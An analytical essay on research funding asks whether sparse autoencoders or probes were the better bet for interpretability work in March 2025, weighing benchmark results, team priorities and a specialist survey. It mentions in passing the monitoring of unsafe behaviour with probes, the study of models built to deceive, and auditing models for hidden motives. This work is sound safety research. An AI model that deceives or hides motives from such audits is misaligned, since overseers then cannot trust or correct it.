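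The evidence from baselines was much clearer. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder probes helped on 113 datasets when the selection process could already choose from five standard types of probe. Under ordinary conditions, it chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the datasets, yet average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also brought no meaningful average improvement when data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, although the researchers had expected them to help there.

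The date of the decision mattered because only a few months earlier, the same researchers had published more favourable results and there were very few negative studies. By the end of March, separate projects had found autoencoders disappointing for probing, for steering models and for removing dangerous knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues considered none of these results decisive on its own, but they worried that there were so few clear successes to weigh against them. They still saw some promise in auditing and in debugging unexplained failures.

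Experienced researchers were also moving to other topics. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. In March 2025 it turned instead to comparing models, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. The team overlapped with Kantamneni's group, so its change of direction added less evidence than it seemed to.

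There was little evidence that probes were being used. Smith and colleagues predicted that they would be useful for low-compute monitoring of unsafe behaviour in leading models.

A funder could still have confused how well a method works with how much further work on it would help. Probes had almost no room left to improve on DeepMind's test of harmful intent, so the next researcher could do more by trying them on harder problems, such as deception.

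Some autoencoder projects were better than others, too. Smith and colleagues recommended finding out why the method failed at practical tasks rather than doing more work on reconstruction scores. They pointed to Matryoshka autoencoders, which used a fairly small change to the training objective and seemed to have reduced some known faults.

On this evidence, the next researcher should have worked on probes, provided the project was hard. With ten researchers to place, a funder could reasonably have assigned one or two to the limits of autoencoders. Assigning a researcher with a 10 per cent chance of finding a fix within a year would have been worthwhile if the fix was worth more than ten times as much as a year's work on probes.

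Specialists were expressing similar views at the time. Respondents to the IAPS survey, which closed on 4 March 2025, agreed unusually closely that validating and applying interpretability methods was promising, but were split over feature and circuit analysis, the area closest to autoencoder research. Although the results only came out in May, the funder could have phoned a few of the respondents before then.

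Nobody could have known in March 2025 that better labels would later improve steering with autoencoders, or that autoencoder features would support a different method's findings in 2026. The funder could have prepared for such surprises by deciding in advance what evidence would reverse the judgement. A good condition would have been that auditors find a hidden motive more often with an autoencoder trained only on general text than without it.
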